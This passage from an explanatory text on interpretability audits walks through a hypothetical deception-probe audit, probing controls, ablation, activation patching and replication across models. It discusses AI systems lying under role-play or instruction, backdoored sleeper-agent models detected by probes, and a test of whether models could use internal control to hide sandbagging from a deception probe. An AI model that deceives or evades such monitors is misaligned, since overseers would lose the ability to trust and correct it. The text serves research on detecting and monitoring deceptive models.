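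Suppose the auditors start with the easiest addition and run the original probe, at its original threshold, on 50 truthful answers from sellers whose cars have no fault. It flags 12, or 24 percent, with an interval of 13 to 38 percent. It had flagged 1 of the 50 truthful answers without role-play. The probe was therefore partly detecting the role or the motive. Replacing the old truthful answers with the new ones lowers its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.88.

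The auditors then test the probe on two other kinds of lie, again with matching truthful answers. The AUROC is 0.85 for lies told on direct instruction and 0.58 for lies told to agree with a mistaken user. The auditors can report that activations at layer 16 of this model carry information that helps to distinguish role-played and instructed lies from true answers in similar situations. They cannot report this for lies that please the user. They also have no useful estimate of how many false alarms the probe would raise until they run it on the ordinary traffic.

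## Testing whether the model uses what the audit reads

So far, the only evidence that the model in the invented audit uses the information at layer 16 is that its lies fell from 50 to 15 under steering, in an experiment without controls.

Another problem is that the auditors read the activation at the last token of each answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so an activation can influence only what comes after it. By the last token the model has already written the lie, so the activation there may record the lie but can't have caused it. If the model uses this information to lie, the information must also be present at earlier tokens, and a test of use has to intervene there.

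### Readable but unused

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses first drew attention in research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score reflects the model's representation or the probe's own ability to learn. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict these labels. The labels are meaningless, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The useful figure is then

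selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have learned almost any labelling, so its score reveals little about ELMo.

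*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task tests only memorisation, because it gives a word like "love" one fixed label when in real English the word can be a noun or a verb. This objection is fair. A control is more informative when it targets a shortcut that the probe might plausibly take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might detect only position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 in AUROC.

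The hypothetical audit needs this kind of control because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 100 training prompts. But even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from its activations. They removed a property from the activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Because several directions may carry the same information, they trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until new probes did about as well as always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent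 of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

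Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common label. But removing this information slightly raised the model's accuracy, from 94.00 to 94.21 percent. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did.

Removing 738 random directions from a vector of 768 numbers causes a drop of 82 points, nearly as large as the 87-point drop from removing grammatical relations. Without this control, the 87-point drop would look like the strongest evidence of use in the table. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT needs, but the evidence is weaker than for parts of speech.

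The result for phrases applies to BERT's last layer on unmasked words. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than the random control did. They suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase structure. Any report that a model doesn't use some information should therefore always state the layer and the task.

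### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues give formulas for two properties that an intervention can test. Let S be the component or direction under study and M be how often the model shows the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts.

necessity = 1 − M(with S ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(with everything except S ablated) / M(intact model)

If a model lies on 50 prompts when intact and on 20 with S ablated, the necessity of S is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If it still lies on 10 when only S works normally, the sufficiency of S is 10/50 = 0.2. Both scores need to be compared with the scores for random sets of components of the same size, as BERT's grammatical relations illustrate. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components that researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in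 a behaviour.

Unlike ablation, steering subtracts a fixed amount from the activation, which may push it far beyond any value it normally takes. The fall in lies could come from that push rather than from the loss of information, so using the steering result in the first formula to report a necessity of 1 − 15/50 = 0.7 would be a mistake.

### Activation patching

Ablation is a blunt test because it can remove several kinds of information at once. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, so the two runs can share everything except the property under test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps:

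1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination), but overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers, token positions and components.

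Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so the patch leaves that information unchanged. The result therefore applies only to the difference between the two prompts.

What patching shows also depends on which run supplies the activation. Copying from a run without the behaviour into a run with it (noising) tests whether the original activation was necessary. Copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it (denoising) tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it. If a lie requires two components, A and B, patching only A can stop the lie in the noising test but may fail to produce it in the denoising test.

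| How the lie depends on A and B | Patch A into a lying run from an honest one | Patch A into an honest run from a lying one |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | The lie stops | No effect |
| Needs either one | No effect | The model lies |

An auditor who runs only one version could therefore miss a component that matters. For example, a seller's lie plausibly requires the model to represent both the fault and the reason to hide it. Patching the representation of the reason into an honest run would then have no effect if that run didn't represent the fault.

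Models also contain backup components, which are normally inactive but, in GPT-2, partly compensate when researchers ablate certain other components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation offset about 70 percent of the lost effect, so ablation could make a component look less than a third as important as it was. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component.

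### Four kinds of evidence that can disagree

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran several of these tests on the same components. The components were attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for simple computations with numbers, dates and times. Quirke distinguishes four properties:

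- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the model's answers.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the task from the head's output.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a different prompt moves the computation with it.

The first three tests gave encouraging results for time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less probable on a typical prompt. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. A probe could read the type of task from the heads' outputs. Quirke then examined the leading head separately. Restoring its output at the prompt's token positions repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the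 answer's positions repaired only 6 percent. The head seemed to help the model process the question, as a head that selected the operation would.

If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the source and destination prompts required the same computation. Irrelevant answer options also became more probable. The head had carried over general information about the source prompt. Without the control, the result would have suggested that the head makes the model add.

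Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests through repair at the prompt's positions, but none passed the fourth. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct repaired all the damage on questions about digits, yet moving its output changed the log-probability of the source's answer by only 0.001. Decodability was particularly uninformative because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the task types at least as well as the selected heads.

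The study is small. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and fixed templates. The transfer results for heads mostly lack confidence intervals, so the control's lead of 0.129 may be noise. Even if it is, the results don't support the claim of a switch, which would require the addition patch to do clearly better than the control.

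A failed transfer could also mean that the method cannot detect a transferable state. Quirke checked this with two positive controls, cases where such a state was known to exist. In the first, injecting a known task direction into a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In the second, Quirke trained three tiny models to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact state that the method could override, with a success rate of 94 percent compared with 33 percent for the best control. Neither result shows that the method would find such a state in the attention heads of a real model when the prompt asks for a different task, so Quirke doesn't claim that transferable states are absent.

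Transfer is the right test when a safety audit claims to have found "the deception direction", because that phrase implies that the direction has the same effect in other situations. That test is too strict for the claim that the model uses a component at all. The Qwen head, for example, mattered to time arithmetic, even though nobody knows exactly what it contributed.

### Success by a route the model does not normally use

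An intervention can also change behaviour in just the expected way without revealing how the model normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is always x, and the network computes it through h₃ alone. The output does not depend on h₁. The second number, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

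Suppose the destination input is 1, giving h = (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, giving (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored number h₁ with the dormant number h₂, also gives an output of 5. The source lies 4/√2 further along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the destination's h. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The inputs differ along this direction only in h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h₂, which is never active in a normal run. An auditor who saw only the outputs could conclude that this direction carries x through the network.

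Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, the model completes it with "Mary", partly by tracking the order of the names. The researchers used optimisation to search one MLP layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model respond as if the names had swapped places. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, increased the preference by 8 percent. When they patched only the part of the direction that can influence the layer's output, the preference fell by 13.5 percent.

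Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such results are ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that the check that reduced 46.7 percent to 13.5 percent can make a correct explanation look wrong. Applying the check to h₃, the true route in the three-number network, leaves only 20 percent of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

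Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. Rescaling restores the full effect for h₃, but also for the misleading direction, so neither version of the check can distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in this network. Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the prediction, so a large shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

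The comparison with the whole layer is more persuasive than the disputed check. If patching part of a layer has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the partial patch has probably created a combination of values that doesn't occur in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues believe they found a genuine representation in the main stream of activations that passes between layers. There, patching the direction and patching the full activation both had large effects (141 and 124 percent, respectively).

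The invented audit also works on that main stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. Steering can still push an activation to values that never occur naturally. The auditors can check for this by comparing h·d after steering with its range over ordinary answers. If steering works only outside that range, it shows that the auditors can control the model through d, but not that the model uses d when it produces ordinary answers.

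### Assumptions behind causal claims

Every method above supports a causal conclusion only under certain conditions, called identifying assumptions. For example, a patching result identifies the normal route only if the patch does not open another one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind several methods, including the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

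| Method | What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with ablation | The concept is concentrated in the ablated part, and ablation removes all of it | Other directions carry the same information, so ablation has no effect even though the model uses the concept |
| Activation patching | The patched components cover every route that matters, the patch opens no new route, and the output measure captures the behaviour | The patch works through a dormant pathway |
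| Sparse autoencoders | The features match the model's own units, each stands for one indivisible concept, and none that matters is missing | Another autoencoder trained on the same model gives different features |

The risk with sparse autoencoders is real. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Joshi and colleagues write that a feature can be easy to interpret without being the only valid way to divide up the activations, and that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

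Lin and Liu also reviewed how often published work states such assumptions. None of the 10 papers had a dedicated section for them, although 6 discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal support without stating the assumptions this required. A further review of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections.

The second review adds much less than its size suggests. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would hardly ever reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so a result of 0 out of 30 was close to inevitable. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review of 10 papers covered main texts, but it had a single coder,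 and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of at random. It shows that prominent papers omit these statements, but it can't be used to estimate how common the omission is.

Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. This recommendation doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these disclosures could become boilerplate. The disclosures would still help readers of a safety report, who often have to work out for themselves whether "the model represents deception" means that a probe could read something or that the model acts on it.

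### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

One reply is that a monitor only has to predict. Barez and colleagues defend this use of probes with a 2024 experiment on models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The experimenters built a direction from pairs of examples as simple as answering yes or no to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The experimenters attributed this to the two groups lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the detector worked even though its direction had no special role in the model.

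A detector can work well by reading a by-product of lying, but it could stop working if later training removed the by-product and not the lying. Causal evidence can help predict such failures. They are less likely if lying depends on what the detector reads, though the model could still learn to lie in another way. For detection, causal evidence is a useful supplement to tests on new data, but it can't replace them.

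Claims about mechanism or control require a test of whether the model uses the information the audit reads. A probe score alone doesn't support the mechanistic claim that "the model knew its answer was false and chose to give it", or the control claim that removing a direction will stop the model from lying.

### Controls for the invented audit

As a control, the auditors repeat their steering experiment with 20 random directions of the same length. They count true and incoherent answers separately, so that a garbled answer isn't counted as honest. Then they ablate the probe's direction at every token position, again using random directions as a control. All the figures are for the 50 deceptive test prompts, and those for random directions are averages.

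| Intervention at layer 16 | Lies | True answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer against the probe's direction | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| Steer against a random direction | 37 | 1 | 12 |
| Ablate the probe's direction | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Ablate a random direction | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Steering stopped 35 lies. It made 22 of those answers true, compared with 1 under the control, so the direction does have a specific effect on lying. The other 13 answers were incoherent, which is weaker evidence because steering in a random direction produces about as many incoherent answers.

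Ablating the direction leaves 44 of the 50 lies, a necessity of 1 − 44/50 = 0.12, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.24. Most of these lies do not depend on this one direction. To look for others, the auditors follow Elazar and colleagues and keep training and ablating probes, using the larger data set, until a new probe can't detect lies at layer 16. Ablating the resulting 15 directions leaves 33 lies, a necessity of 0.34, while ablating 15 random directions leaves 49. So the layer holds more of the relevant information than the original probe found. The remaining 33 lies may rely on a backup, on information that passes through the layer in a form linear probes can't read, or on something unrelated.

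Finally, the auditors test transfer. In the source prompts, a dishonest seller says that a car's faulty gearbox is fine. In the destination prompts, a frank seller of the same car admits the fault. The auditors copy the layer 16 activation at the last token of the prompt from source to destination, and the frank seller then denies the fault in 30 of 50 cases.

This result could mean that the patch transferred a decision to lie, or only the answer "the gearbox is fine". To distinguish the two, the auditors run a same-answer control, patching in the activation from an honest seller whose gearbox is fine. The frank seller then denies the fault in 28 of 50 cases. Because the two patches give such similar results, the auditors have no evidence that the original patch transferred dishonesty and not just the answer.

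The auditors can report that the probe's direction influences some of this model's role-played lies, and that steering against it corrects some false answers that steering equally hard in a random direction does not. These results don't show where the model decides to lie, or that removing the direction would prevent it from lying.

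## Replication across models, sizes and training runs

All the results of the invented audit come from one model and one team. If a second team repeated the work and got a different answer, the interpretation would depend on what they had repeated, because researchers use "replication" for at least four different exercises.

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What a success shows |
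|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code | Model, data and settings | The published numbers follow from the code |
| Repeats the procedure with new seeds and data | Model | The result does not depend on one lucky sample |
| Repeats the procedure on another model | Procedure | The procedure works on more than one model |
| Looks for the same mechanism in another model | Explanation | Both models produce the behaviour in the same way |

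A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting values of a network's parameters.

Rerunning a study's code does not show that the study was well designed, but it takes little effort and catches mistakes. Cooney and colleagues, for example, found the misplaced threshold in the Goldowsky-Dill probe by working from the released code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that evaluates interpretability studies by running their code. Failures were most common on code quality and on whether the results justified the conclusions. The agent's verdicts sometimes changed between runs, but a majority vote over three runs agreed with human judges 89.4 percent of the time.

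### Stability within one model

Barez and colleagues give formulas for how stable a finding is when the model stays the same. To test the effect of seeds, an auditor runs the method K times, scores the similarity of every pair of results, and averages the scores:

seed stability = [1 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features or directions found in run i, and Align measures the similarity between two sets. For single directions of length one, a natural choice is the cosine similarity, d₁·d₂, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If three runs give pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the stability is their average, 0.6. The separate values are worth reporting too, because the average doesn't show that two runs nearly agree and the third differs from both.

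The score also needs a comparison with chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore far too high to be chance, but the two directions are still about 66 degrees apart.

An auditor testing whether a probe replicates has to vary the training examples as well as the seed, as Barez and colleagues recommend. Changing the seed alone is rarely enough. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every seed produces nearly the same probe.

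Their formula for paraphrases measures whether an intervention has the same effect when someone rewords the prompt:

paraphrase consistency = average over prompts of [1 − Var(s) / mean(s²)]

Here s is the size of the effect, and the auditor calculates its variance and mean square over several paraphrases of one prompt. Suppose steering lowers the probability of a lie by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on three paraphrases. The variance is 0.047, the mean square is 0.207, and the consistency is 0.77. The score is 1 when the effects are identical and 0 when they average to zero. But the score does not reflect the size or sign of the average effect. An intervention that always lowers the probability by 0.01 scores 1, and so does one that always raises it by 0.5. The consistency score is therefore informative only alongside the average effect.

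Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring sensitivity to settings such as the layer by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by their average. For AUROC, it makes sense to subtract 0.5 from each result first, because 0.5 is the score for guessing. Otherwise, a probe that ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 around an average of 0.75 has a sensitivity of only 0.4, even though its best result is four times as far above guessing as its worst.

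### Comparing directions between models

Cosine similarity works in these cases because every run uses the same model. Two models trained separately don't share coordinates. For example, a second model could store the same information as the four two-number activations from the first section, but rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). If its later layers had learned to use the rotated numbers, it would behave exactly like the first model.

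The deceptive answers now lie at (−5, 4) and (−3, 6), and the honest ones at (−1, 1) and (1, 3). Along the old direction, (0.6, 0.8), the deceptive answers score 0.2 and 3.0, and so do the honest ones. The direction therefore cannot separate the groups in this model, although it separated them perfectly in the other. Recomputing the difference-in-means direction gives (−0.8, 0.6), and the scores return to 6.4 and 6.0 for the deceptive answers and 1.4 and 1.0 for the honest ones.

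Real models may differ in roughly this way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the concept vectors of different models agree approximately up to a rotation. But activations can also differ in length and scale. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Among examples of the same class, the average variance of one activation entry was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model.

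To compare models A and B, they ran both on the same neutral text and fitted a linear map that predicts B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

A steering direction is a displacement, so the constant c cancels and the direction in B is M d. A probe turns an activation into a score, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted a second map from B to A, h_A ≈ N h_B + c′. Substituting this into the probe's score, w·h_A, gives (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the probe to use in B is Nᵀw. Neither map uses labelled examples of the concept, so a transferred probe can succeed only if the two models encode the concept in corresponding ways.

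Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of the advantage over guessing that the second model's own probe had. For instance, if that model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the transferred probe has 0.84, the transferred probe keeps 0.34/0.40 = 85 percent, since guessing scores 0.50. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, so the difference is less certain than this count suggests.

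A fine-tuned model is a partial exception. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's parameters and usually leaves the coordinates of its internal representations much the same, so an auditor can try a probe trained on the parent directly on the fine-tuned model.

Whether two models share a mechanism is a harder question. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond:

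- the function they perform
- when they appear during training
- their position in the network
- how they interact with other components
- the region of weight or activation space they occupy

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all of these runs, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position in the network varied much more than their timing. A claim that two models have "the same head" should therefore specify in what respect, because the heads could match in timing but not in position. Trott measured where the heads directed their attention. Attending to the previous token is necessary for the proposed function but does not prove that the heads perform it.

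### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have to describe a mechanism correctly in one model before they can find it in another. Three studies of a very small network show how difficult it is to get that description right. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five items and must output the result of applying both. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs and researchers can test every one.

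*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up but concluded that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as all those that send item 1 to position 5. In this account, the network can identify the answer by combining many of these responses.

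Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well. For the rest, they looked for signs that the network stores or multiplies matrices and found none, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Both studies passed peer review.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the task and found the patterns described in both studies. They proposed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, which also makes the neurons respond to cosets. They tested explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. An explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee or none.

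The coset explanation gave no useful accuracy guarantee for any of the 100 networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. A guarantee can fail because the proof is too cautious, but inspection showed that many of these networks did not match the explanation.

The 100 networks had the same design and task and virtually perfect accuracy, yet a single explanation covered only about half of them. Training runs that differ only in their seed can therefore produce identical behaviour in different ways, which is directly relevant to audits of larger models.

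Stander and colleagues had also supported their explanation with causal interventions, such as swapping the network's two sets of input vectors, which reduced accuracy to about 1 percent as they predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply and got similar results. Passing these tests was therefore only weak support for the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

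Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue for continuous review of published findings. They describe the first two studies as both partly correct but not comparable because of their methods. The two groups studied the same network and task but differed in what they measured and what they accepted as confirmation, so rerunning either group's code would not have settled the disagreement.

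### The introspection dispute

Attempts to replicate findings about large models often test a different claim from the original. Research on introspection is a good example. Introspection matters to auditors because a model that could report its own internal states would provide another check on a probe, but one that could control those states might evade the probe.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested both abilities in Claude models. In the reporting experiment, Lindsey built a vector for a concept such as "justice" by subtracting the model's average activation for other words from its activation when asked about that word. Lindsey then steered the model with this vector while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent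 of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one.

Models without post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) reported injected concepts no more often than they reported one when nothing had been injected. The results therefore show that some Claude models can sometimes report an injected concept, but not that language models in general can.

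An independent attempt to repeat this on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. At low strengths the model wrote normally but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. If the 400 trials were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below 0.75 percent. However, they covered only two concepts, and Lindsey found that success depends on the concept. If only one concept in five works, a test of two would find nothing 64 percent of the time. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, which stores numbers at lower precision.

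This result is evidence against the general claim that any sufficiently large model with post-training can introspect in this way, but it does not affect the finding about Claude.

Other work on open models suggests that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that two of the largest open models could detect injections but tended to make up what the concept was. The most common wrong guess in both was "apple", which was also among the most common false alarms from one of the Claude variants that Lindsey tested. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel reproduced detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2025.

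*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters retains some information about which concept was injected. The researchers injected the concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The model answered with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say words related to the concept could not produce the right answer. Injections also made the model more likely to report an injection, but some of this increase was not specific to introspection, because they also shifted its answers to unrelated confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. The disagreement with Lederman and Mahowald may be due to the protocol as much as to the models.

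Lindsey's experiment on control has replicated more widely. The researcher tells a model to copy out a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, then measures how strongly the model's activations align with the vector for that word. Alignment was stronger when the instruction was to think about the word in every Claude model Lindsey tested. Later tests found the same in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters.

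Even the smallest models showed the effect, and it had no clear trend with size, so a simple attention mechanism may be responsible. The same work tested whether two of the Qwen models could use this control to hide sandbagging from a deception probe. Instructing them to do so did not lower the probe's performance. The 14 successes do not offset the failure on Llama 405B, because the two experiments tested different abilities.

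The work on 14 models also shows that a procedure can't always be repeated exactly. A few entries in Gemma's activations are so large that they dominate cosine similarity, and the results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted an average activation. This correction was reasonable and used no information about the concept, but researchers should choose such adjustments before seeing the results.

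### Trends with model size

If a finding gets weaker or stronger with model size, tests on small models could mislead auditors about larger ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size on ordinary test data. When the text was in eight other styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

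The apparent decline in deception detection as models grew came from narrow training data. When Kumar added four of the styles to that data, the AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger, so the information had been present in both models.

Kumar retrained probes for only these two sizes, and the result does not explain why the same narrow data did more harm in the larger model. All the lies came from instructions to deceive, and the model may have answered correctly in 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive examples in the main data set. The result is good evidence against the trend, but much weaker evidence that the probes would detect lies the model was not instructed to tell.

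Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, has produced a similar reversal. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that this ability grows with model size according to a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* tested 11 models, with more sizes from each family, and found that no single power law fitted. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, probes worked best at a late layer in the smaller models and an early layer in the larger ones. An auditor who probed every model at the same relative depth could mistake this shift for a change in the strength of the representation.

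The number of models in a study can also overstate how widely its result holds. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested a method called contrast-consistent search on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The method needs no labels. It adds "Yes" and "No" to a statement and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that minimise

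(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. Sadiekh and colleagues applied such probes to pairs of safe and harmful statements and measured how often the probe agreed with both or rejected both:

contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

A perfectly consistent probe scores 0 on the index. One control was to replace the word "not" with the meaningless "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by an average of 0.322, compared with 0.073 for a change in how the pairs were written. This is good evidence that the probes respond to negation and not just to the form of the sentence.

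Sadiekh and colleagues' results support the method only for the larger models they tested, although they conclude that it works at every size. The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy in 28 percent of the larger models' layers and 1.6 percent of the smaller models'. For the main comparison, they kept only models that reached 62.5 percent accuracy in some group of layers, which removed the clearest failures. The convincing results come from seven models in two families, Llama 3 and Gemma. Even among results with at least 75 percent accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by assigning every statement a probability of one half.

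### How many models are enough?

Suppose a procedure works on all three of the models that a team tries. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the lower limit on p, the share of all models where it works, is

p = 0.05^(1/3) = 0.37

The three successes are therefore compatible with a procedure that fails on 63 percent of models. Fourteen successes in 14 models would raise the lower limit on the success rate to 81 percent, and 59 in 59 would raise it to 95 percent.

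These limits apply only if the models are a random sample, which they almost never are. Trott points out that it is unclear what would make a sample of language models representative. Researchers mostly choose well-known models they can download and afford to run. Models from one family also share much of their design and training data. If models in a family always gave the same result, 14 models from three families would count as three, and the limit would fall back to 37 percent.

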